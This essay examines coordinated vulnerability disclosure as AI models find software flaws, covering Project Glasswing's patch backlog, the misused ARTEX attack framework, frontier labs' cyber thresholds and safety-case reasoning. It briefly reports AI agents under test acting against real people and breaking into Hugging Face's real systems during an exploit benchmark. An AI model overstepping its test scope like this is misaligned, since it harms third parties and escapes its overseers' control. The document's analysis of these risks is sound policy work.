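Software security has a long-established procedure for delaying publication, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker of the product privately, and publishes after there has been time to fix it. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* presents this as a compromise between publishing everything at once and never telling anyone. Immediate publication gives attackers a flaw that nobody can yet fix, while permanent secrecy leaves users unable to protect themselves and reduces the pressure on the maker to fix the flaw.

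The current international standard is ISO/IEC 29147, which ISO (2018) confirmed in 2024 and has since marked for revision. It is addressed to vendors, the companies that make the products. According to ISS, Serbia's standards body, the draft scope of the revision covers anyone who practises disclosure, which would include AI laboratories that find flaws in other people's software. A companion report, ISO (2022), names six stages:

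1. Preparation: the vendor publishes a policy that tells researchers where to send reports and what testing it allows.
2. Receipt: a researcher reports a flaw privately, and the vendor acknowledges the report.
3. Verification: the vendor checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
4. Remediation development: the vendor writes a patch or finds another way to reduce the risk.
5. Release: the vendor publishes the fix and a description of the flaw.
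6. Post-release: users install the fix, and the vendor deals with any problems it causes.

A coordinator can help if the researcher and the vendor can't reach each other or if a flaw affects many products. In the United States, CISA does this, including for industrial control systems. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* sets out five steps: collecting reports, analysing them, working with the vendor on a fix, giving users time to apply it, and publishing. Idaho National Laboratory does much of the practical work. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) explains that an analyst there checks that the flaw is new and puts the researcher in touch with the vendor.

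If a vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish 45 days after its first attempt at contact, even without a patch. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, also aims to publish after 45 days, and may do so sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. These deadlines give vendors a reason to act. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), guidance from CISA and its partners in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, adds that long secrecy doesn't necessarily reduce risk. Attackers may find the flaw themselves, and a secret is more likely to leak as more people learn it.

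### Why industrial equipment needs longer

A disclosure deadline of 45 or 90 days suits software that updates automatically, but it can be too short for industrial equipment. This equipment often runs for decades, sometimes after its maker has stopped supporting it. Operators have to test that a patch won't disrupt the process, and may have to stop the process to install it, so many wait for a planned maintenance shutdown.

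Suppose every plant that uses a certain controller shuts down once a year, on dates spread evenly over the year. Only about 8% of the plants will have had a chance to install a patch 30 days after it appears, about 12% after 45 days and about 25% after 90. Full technical details published on any of these dates would reach attackers while most plants were still vulnerable.

Keeping the flaw secret for a year would also be risky, because operators who don't know about it can't protect themselves in other ways. It is usually better to tell operators early which product is affected and how to shield it, for instance by taking it off the internet, and to withhold the working attack, which they don't need. Withholding the attack gives less protection than it once did, since the leading models can turn many known flaws into working exploits, at least in ordinary software.

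The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act adds legal deadlines for products with digital elements, which include industrial controllers. Since 11 September 2026, the Act, as adopted in 2024, has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They give officials better evidence, but outsiders may not see it because the reports don't automatically become public.

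Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then have a coordinated disclosure policy and handle flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but the duty to fix flaws generally covers them only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The Act may therefore require the manufacturer of a controller installed in 2015 to report an attack to authorities but not to write a patch.

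### Project Glasswing's backlog

AI strains the process in a different way, by finding flaws faster than people can check and fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after the code, many of them volunteers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

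| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck drew a harsher conclusion from the same data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry per finding. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed. It describes these as almost 13% of the 5,276 valid ledger entries, but they are 92% of those entries and 13% of all 37,966 findings.

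Anthropic's count of 629 fixed flaws and VulnCheck's count of 217 are both genuine. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while VulnCheck counts only entries with the status "fixed". Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the reported flaws by Anthropic's measure and 4% by VulnCheck's. VulnCheck also divides 217 by all 37,966 findings, which gives 0.6%, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

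The two measures also show different trends. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes between early September and early November. By Anthropic's measure, the share of flaws patched has doubled since 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). But the number of unpatched flaws tripled over that period, from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At three fixes a day, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

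This calculation is pessimistic in some respects. Some reports are mistaken or describe flaws not worth fixing, and many are too recent for anyone to expect a patch yet. A fairer measure would be the share of each month's reports fixed within, say, 90 days. The dashboard also leaves out flaws that companies find and patch in their own products through Glasswing.

The quality of the reports matters as much as their number. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% real flaws covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without this review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, judged that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities. Another six were of low severity, and nine were still awaiting assessment.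 VulnCheck links these reports to OSS Scanner. That service sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). One project's experience with unreviewed reports doesn't refute the 94.2% figure, but it shows why that rate shouldn't be applied to all 37,966 findings.

VulnCheck also argues that the danger is exaggerated, since attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is useful evidence against treating every discovery as an imminent attack. But the rate may be low partly because private reporting got flaws fixed before attackers could use them, as it is meant to. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, so both sides have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers.

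Most of this work concerns ordinary software, but the surge in newly found flaws is reaching infrastructure too. In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, Geller (2026) reports on flaws in connected devices that illustrate the continuing weaknesses of critical infrastructure. The US government has set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the response to newly found flaws. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that its promises were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

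### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws the company reports from January 2027. The company argues that AI can now help maintainers write fixes, and that if one model can find a flaw, another increasingly can too.

The second argument depends on the rate of rediscovery. If r is the chance that an attacker independently finds a flaw in any given month, then

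P(rediscovery within m months) = 1 − (1 − r)^m

If r, the monthly chance that an attacker finds the flaw, is an illustrative 2%, the chance over a three-month wait is about 6%, and secrecy adds little risk. If r is 20%, the chance is 49% over three months and 20% over one month. A shorter wait then reduces the time during which attackers may know of the flaw and users don't.

Anthropic says that rediscovery is increasing but gives no rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The rise in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 in two months therefore shows that Anthropic cleaned up its list. It doesn't measure how often attackers find the same flaws, although VulnCheck takes it as evidence that other people are finding them first.

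Faster publication helps only users who can act on it. Anthropic accepts that makers of critical infrastructure software can't always fix a flaw in 30 or 45 days, and promises to agree a schedule with those who can't. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it will also generally wait 30 days after a patch appears before publishing full technical details, and may wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to install. That exception matters greatly for OT, since in the example of yearly shutdowns 92% of plants would still be waiting to install the patch after 30 days. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, its target is seven days, because further secrecy would mainly keep the victims uninformed.

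### What outsiders can check

Vulnerability disclosure is designed for flaws that someone can eventually fix, after which the details can be published. An AI model's general ability to attack networks has no patch, so a laboratory may never be able to publish everything about a dangerous test. Laboratories and evaluators instead use several forms of partial disclosure.

| What they release | What a reader can verify | What a reader has to trust |
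|---|---|---|
| Scores and methods | Whether the numbers support the conclusion, and whether the test was large enough | That the runs went as described and the successes were genuine |
| A redacted report | The set-up and the reasoning in the remaining text | That the missing parts don't weaken the conclusion |
| A private briefing to a government | At most, that the briefing took place | The evidence, and how well officials examined it |
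| Review by outside experts under confidentiality | Who reviewed the work, what they could see and what they concluded | The reviewers' skill and independence |

Scores and methods are the most useful things to publish for most readers. AISI published the number of attempts on its cyber ranges, which was enough to show that the difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten could be due to chance. Publishing the tasks lets other people repeat the test, but future models may then learn the answers in training. Keeping some tasks private avoids this but prevents outsiders from repeating that part of the test.

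Redaction is reasonable when the missing text would identify a target that is still vulnerable. OpenAI did this when it withheld the names of the browser and operating system that GPT-6 Astra broke into. The risk is that the company choosing what to remove has an interest in the conclusion. It can reduce this risk by marking each cut, giving the reason for it, and having an independent reader of the full version confirm that the cuts don't change the conclusion. It can also restore the text once the vendor has fixed the flaw.

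Private briefings can help officials make safety decisions without informing the public. Officials may have intelligence that the company lacks and the authority to ask for more evidence. But if a government agency repeats the company's claim, readers may mistake the repetition for a second source. The agency can prevent this by stating whether it examined the evidence itself or relied on the company's account.

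Confidential review can make a claim much more credible, but only if the laboratory can't hide unfavourable results. Suppose a reviewer would confirm 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A published confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If the laboratory can consult three such reviewers independently and publish only a favourable answer, a false claim has a 27% chance of passing (1 − 0.9³) and a true one almost always passes, so the ratio falls to about 3.7. Before it knows the result, the laboratory should therefore name the reviewer and agree to publish the conclusion. Readers also need to know who paid for the review and whether the laboratory could edit it.

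Anthropic's ledger uses another method, which lets readers check withheld details later. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can practically work out the description from the code, but changing even one word of the description would change the code. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic also says it never removes hashes from the ledger, which would keep it from quietly dropping a finding that turns out to be wrong.

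A matching hash proves that the text hasn't changed, but it doesn't prove that the text was true. An AI laboratory could still publish a hash of the complete transcripts of an attack test on the day it announces a result, then release the transcripts once the flaws are fixed. Critics would then know that the laboratory hadn't changed them in the meantime.

Evaluators should disclose their own failures as well as the models'. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August 2026 that AI agents under test had acted against real people and organisations. An evaluator that publishes such an embarrassing result gives readers some reason to believe its more flattering ones, particularly if outsiders can also examine the incident, as AISI intends METR to do.

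### ARTEX and the limits of withdrawal

Openly releasing a tool makes claims about it easy to check, because anyone can run it and study its code, but it also gives attackers the tool. One example is ARTEX, an AI framework for penetration testing that a developer using the name Autumn-27 released as open-source software in July 2026. It coordinates several AI agents, each working on a different part of an intrusion, and uses whichever language model the user supplies. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reports that the FBI dates malicious use to at least August.

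The developer, Autumn-27, removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes a statement in which Autumn-27 called the misuse "entirely counter to my original intent", denied any link to the attacks and said there would be no further updates. But other people had already copied the code, and Cox spoke to several who were still distributing it.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), an account of the FBI's December notice on AI-driven attacks, reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared in the data after the withdrawal. That is about 160 new panels a day, compared with roughly 10 a day between the release and the withdrawal.

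These figures show that withdrawing the code didn't stop the tool from spreading. Nobody knows whether it sped up or slowed the spread, because use may already have been growing quickly and news of the attacks gave ARTEX publicity. The number of users is also uncertain, because one person can run several panels or move a panel to a new address, and a careful user can hide one from the scan.

The figures also don't show how many attackers there are, because researchers and authorised testers run ARTEX too. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported in November that at least a tenth of some 1,400 installations were in use alongside other malicious tools. Even that tenth may include legitimate testers, since they use many of the same tools as criminals. ThreatRoundup mentions a campaign against more than 200 organisations, which the security firm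 CrowdStrike linked to ARTEX, and five attacks involving AI agents, which the Swiss authorities confirmed. These confirmed cases are far fewer than the thousands of panels, partly because some use is legitimate and partly because investigators can see so little.

Defenders have good reasons to want open tools. A small utility that can't afford professional testers could use one to look for weaknesses in its office network, but it should never point one at live control equipment. Security firms can study the code and learn to recognise attacks that use it. Researchers can test claims about AI agents' abilities without relying on the company that built them. Keeping a tool private also does little to stop a skilled group that can write its own.

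The main argument against release is that it helps people who could not have built such a tool. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that frameworks of this kind lower the skill that attackers need and speed up intrusions. Attackers can also act on a release immediately, while a utility has to find staff to run the tool and then fix the problems it reveals. The net effect depends on how many defenders would use the tool and how quickly they could make repairs. Release may be better where the defenders are well-staffed companies, but a delay is probably better where they are infrastructure operators that patch once a year.

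A developer can introduce such a delay by giving the tool first to known defenders and security firms, then releasing it more widely once they have had time to prepare. Anthropic takes a similar approach with its strongest models, and Kovacs reports that it has brought 11 firms into a programme to help defenders of OT. However, restricting access may exclude small organisations and prevent independent researchers from checking the developer's claims.

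CyberStrikeAI, another AI testing tool, is a similar case. The security company ThreatBook discontinued its open-source version after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). A copy can also become more capable after updates end. ARTEX, for example, relies on a separate language model, which the user can replace with a newer one.

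## How much evidence developers and governments need before acting

How much evidence a decision needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Advising operators to take controllers off the internet needs little evidence, because following the advice does them little harm even if it is mistaken. Restricting an AI model needs stronger evidence, because a mistaken restriction takes a tool away from everyone who was using it well. Blaming a state for an attack also needs stronger evidence, because a government that blames the wrong state may start a dispute it can't easily end.

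### A rule for deciding

A simple rule is to act when

p × H × s > C

Here p is the probability of harm if nobody acts, H is the size of the harm, s is the share of it that the action would prevent, and C is the cost of the action. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile:

break-even probability = C ÷ (H × s)

Suppose a small water utility has a controller exposed to the internet (all numbers here are invented). The chance that an attack stops the plant within a year is 2%, and a stoppage would cost $1 million. Taking the controller off the internet would cost $5,000 and prevent 80% of the expected loss. The expected saving is $16,000 (0.02 × $1,000,000 × 0.8), which is more than the cost, so the utility should do it. The same would be true if the chance of a stoppage were anything above 0.625%.

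The relevant probability here is that of an attack by anybody, with or without AI.

Now suppose a government is considering restricting a powerful model for a year because attackers with access to it might do $10 billion of damage. The restriction would prevent only 20% of that damage, because most of the attackers would switch to another model or manage without one, and it would cost $500 million in lost work, including work by defenders. It would break even if the probability of the damage without the restriction were 25%. At a probability of 5%, it would prevent an expected $100 million of damage, a fifth of its cost.

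Uplift affects this calculation through s, the share of the damage that the restriction prevents. If the attackers had no substitute and the restriction prevented 80% of the damage, the break-even probability would fall to about 6%. Evidence about what attackers could do without the model therefore matters as much as evidence about what they could do with it. s also falls over time. AISI has estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If that is right, a restriction on a closed model may prevent little damage after that period.

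Blaming a state needs a slightly different rule, because most of the cost arises only if the accusation is wrong. If a correct accusation brings a benefit B, a false one does damage L, and q is the probability that the state is guilty, a government should make the accusation only when q × B > (1 − q) × L, which means

q > L ÷ (B + L)

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the government needs to be more than 90% sure before making one.

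Dividing the odds at each threshold by the starting odds gives the strength of evidence needed to reach it. The table shows the results for invented starting probabilities.

| Decision | Claim | Starting probability | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a controller | Somebody will disrupt the plant this year | 2% | 0.6% | None, already above the threshold |
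| Restrict a model | Attackers with the model will cause the damage | 5% | 25% | 6.3 |
| Blame a state | That state carried out the attack | 20% | 90% | 36 |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, like the AI-style script in the first section's example, would be far too weak to justify the second or third decision.

### When the probability is disputed

The rule works badly when experts disagree about p and their estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of the $10 billion disaster at 1% and another at 40%. The restriction, which costs $500 million, would save $20 million by the first estimate and $800 million by the second. Averaging the two estimates gives 20.5% and a saving of $410 million, so the government should not restrict the model. If it trusts the more worried adviser twice as much as the other, the average is 27% and the saving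 is $540 million, so it should restrict the model. The decision depends on how much the government trusts each adviser, which the formula does not determine.

A disagreement that wide about the exposed controller would not change the decision, because even the low estimate of 1% is above the break-even probability of 0.625%. It therefore helps to calculate the break-even probability before debating the actual one. If the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, a decision-maker can gather better evidence, or take a smaller, easily reversed step while the evidence comes in.

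On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model that became GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level on its scale. That is a much weaker claim than saying the model had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by monitoring all of the model's tool use, including inside the company. It had already made monitoring compulsory for tool-using training and tests of its strongest models, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

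OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, partly because AI agents taking its ExploitGym test had broken into Hugging Face's real systems in July. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

Suspicion was enough to justify monitoring and a delay, both of which OpenAI could reverse. The decision was easier than a government's would have been because OpenAI bore most of the burden itself.

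### Cyber thresholds in the current frameworks

The large AI companies have specified in advance what level of ability should trigger stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing a model that reaches the High level. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

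A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Both conditions concern demonstrated ability. Neither names infrastructure, although OpenAI's list of catastrophes to prevent does. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are sufficient.

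In practice, OpenAI also acts on what it expects its models to be able to do. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company had begun planning as if every new model could reach the High level. One reason was that scores on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% for a model released in August 2025 to 76% for one released in November.

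Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, uses critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the cyber level if it gave attackers enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold is closer to the real concern than a test score is, but it is harder to measure. It doesn't include a figure for "enough" or mention critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 the company added "tracked" levels in some fields.

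According to ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body at Google must approve a safety case before general release of a model at a critical level. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

By contrast, the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force from October 2024 to February 2026 listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. This let the company respond to evidence that a fixed threshold might miss, but gave outsiders no threshold to hold it to. Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy in February 2026, partly to make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026),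 in force since July, provides for published risk reports, with rules on redactions and outside review.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires every company that signs its safety chapter to assess four risks. One is cyber offence, defined as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories must carry out a structured risk assessment before major decisions such as a release or a large training run.

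The voluntary code sets out one way to meet the AI Act's mandatory requirements for the most advanced models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Those requirements are to test the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Each company sets its own risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and makes the first judgement, under the Commission's supervision. The code also gives companies two days to report a serious incident affecting critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

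| Framework | Is critical infrastructure named? | Trigger for cyber | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In the list of catastrophes, not in the Critical threshold | Demonstrated ability, with some planning on expectation | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
| Google DeepMind | Not in the 2025 definition of the cyber level | Uplift sufficient to add severe expected harm | A corporate governance body |
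| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in the 2024 to early 2026 versions | None in those versions, which listed cyber for investigation | Anthropic, with outside review of its risk reports |
| EU code | Yes | Tiers set by each company, mainly by ability | The company first, then the Commission |

A rule that names critical infrastructure makes little difference unless somebody also tests whether models can enable attacks on it. A company could assess cyber offence under the EU code by testing its model only on browsers and office networks, and it would learn almost nothing about whether the model could disrupt a pumping station.

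### The latest classifications

OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case of a company applying its own threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the rating on benchmark scores and on the experts' tests described earlier, against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. While trying to exploit 20 recent browser flaws, the model also found and exploited two previously unknown ones.

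It is debatable whether this meets the threshold as written, because the threshold requires success against "many" hardened critical systems and the experts tested two. Irregular, the outside tester, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, even though it had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. OpenAI therefore had to use its judgement. It was probably right to choose the higher rating, because the risk of giving attackers a model with weaker safeguards was worse than the risk of imposing unnecessary checks on some users.

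Later evidence supports the rating. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had put the network through a security review and had not planted a way in, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of earlier ranges. Both models solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is relevant to OpenAI's second condition, a complete attack on a hardened target, though a company network is not a control system. OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 again includes tests for the Critical level, and the Institute's result gives no reason to expect a lower rating for the newer model.

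The evidence for the other two companies is less clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below Google's critical level, but Google has since released stronger models, so that result is a poor guide to them. Anthropic has tended to compare its models with each other, and those results can't be compared with OpenAI's rating. Anthropic's decision to give only selected organisations access to its Mythos models is perhaps better evidence of how dangerous it thinks they are.

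### Showing that a model is too weak

A developer can argue in a safety case that its safeguards will stop misuse, or that the model is too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards. The second is called an inability argument. It is attractive because the developer doesn't have to show that every filter will hold. For an attack on a water plant, it might go like this:

1. The developer specifies the harm and the attackers, for example a small criminal group that wants to cut off a town's water.
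2. It works out which stages of the attack the group could not manage without AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for stages where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage.
3. It chooses a test that is easier than one of those stages, so that a model that fails the test should also fail in a real attack.
4. Testers try hard to get the model to pass, and it fails.
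5. The developer concludes that the group would still be stuck at that stage, after allowing a margin for better tools and larger budgets.

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because, in its tests, the model could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself, although it could find flaws and write parts of an exploit. OpenAI claimed only that the model lacked this particular ability, not that it was harmless.

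The argument fails at its fourth step when tests are saturated, meaning that the leading models pass them almost every time. A model that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder task, but passing the easy test doesn't show whether it can do the harder task. Once a model passes every test, the developer has no failures left to cite. It then can't rule out that the model is dangerous, which is the position OpenAI described in August, although the results don't prove the danger either.

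Harder tests are only a partial remedy. If a model fails a test much easier than a real attack, the developer has a wide margin of safety. That margin is gone if the model fails only tests about as hard as the attack, because slightly better tools might then let it carry out the attack.

Few tests measure whether AI models can attack operational technology, so a developer can't conclude that its model is unable to disrupt a water plant just because nobody has seen it do so. The few existing results count against that conclusion, since one model has completed AISI's small industrial cyber range.

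Without an inability argument, the safety case has to rest on safeguards. On OpenAI's set of requests designed to trick models into giving cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These refusal rates don't measure the share of harm prevented, which is what the decision rule requires. If an attacker could try ten such requests on GPT-6 Astra, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one got through (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including filters outside the model and closer checks on suspicious accounts. The share of harm prevented could therefore be much higher or lower than the refusal rate.

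### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The model is withheld if developers must show that it is safe, and released if governments must show that it is dangerous.

Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the law should put much of the burden on developers. Companies building the most capable models would have to test them for catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act. The case for this is that developers have the best evidence, can collect it before anybody is hurt, and profit from releasing the models. Outsiders usually learn what a model can do only after attackers also have access to it. A sceptic could reply that the rules might favour a company that can already afford such testing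 over its smaller rivals.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing side in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that restrictions on models shouldn't be the main protection, because a model can't reliably tell a defender's request from an attacker's, and that society should invest in downstream defences, such as finding and fixing flaws sooner. They also argue that restricting models concentrates them in a few hands and leaves everyone else less able to cope with an attack. Their argument is persuasive for software that updates itself within days, but less so for plants that install patches once a year, where attackers could use a new model long before the defences caught up.

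OpenAI rated its own model Critical but still released it, and it expected the model's safeguards to cause defenders more friction at first than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to security, and that a flagged task stops if the user reaches the model through the API. Because attackers are rare, a filter can stop more legitimate tasks than malicious ones. For example, if one task in 1,000 is malicious, a filter that stops 95% of malicious tasks and 1% of legitimate ones would stop about ten legitimate tasks for every malicious one.

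OpenAI varies access by user. It first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In November it introduced *GPT-6 Cyber*, a specialised model for finding and fixing flaws. Varying access makes the restrictions less of a burden on defenders OpenAI has approved, but a small utility with no security staff is unlikely to be among the first to apply.

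People who warn that restricting a model would hurt defenders should also provide some evidence, because they are claiming that the model gives defenders uplift. The number of flaws a model finds is a weak measure of that uplift, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Maintainers may leave most reported flaws unpatched for months, as Project Glasswing's backlog shows. A better measure would be how much sooner defenders with the model fix serious flaws than similar defenders without it.

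The burden of proof should probably also depend on whether a developer can reverse the release. Suppose releasing a safe model brings $100 million in benefits and releasing a dangerous one does $50 million of damage a month. A company that hosts its model might notice the danger and withdraw the model after one month, so a mistake would cost $50 million. Release is then worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is below about 67% (100 ÷ 150). If the company publishes the weights, it can't recall them, and the damage might continue for two years until defences catch up. A mistake would then cost $1.2 billion, and the company should publish only if the probability is below about 8% (100 ÷ 1,300).
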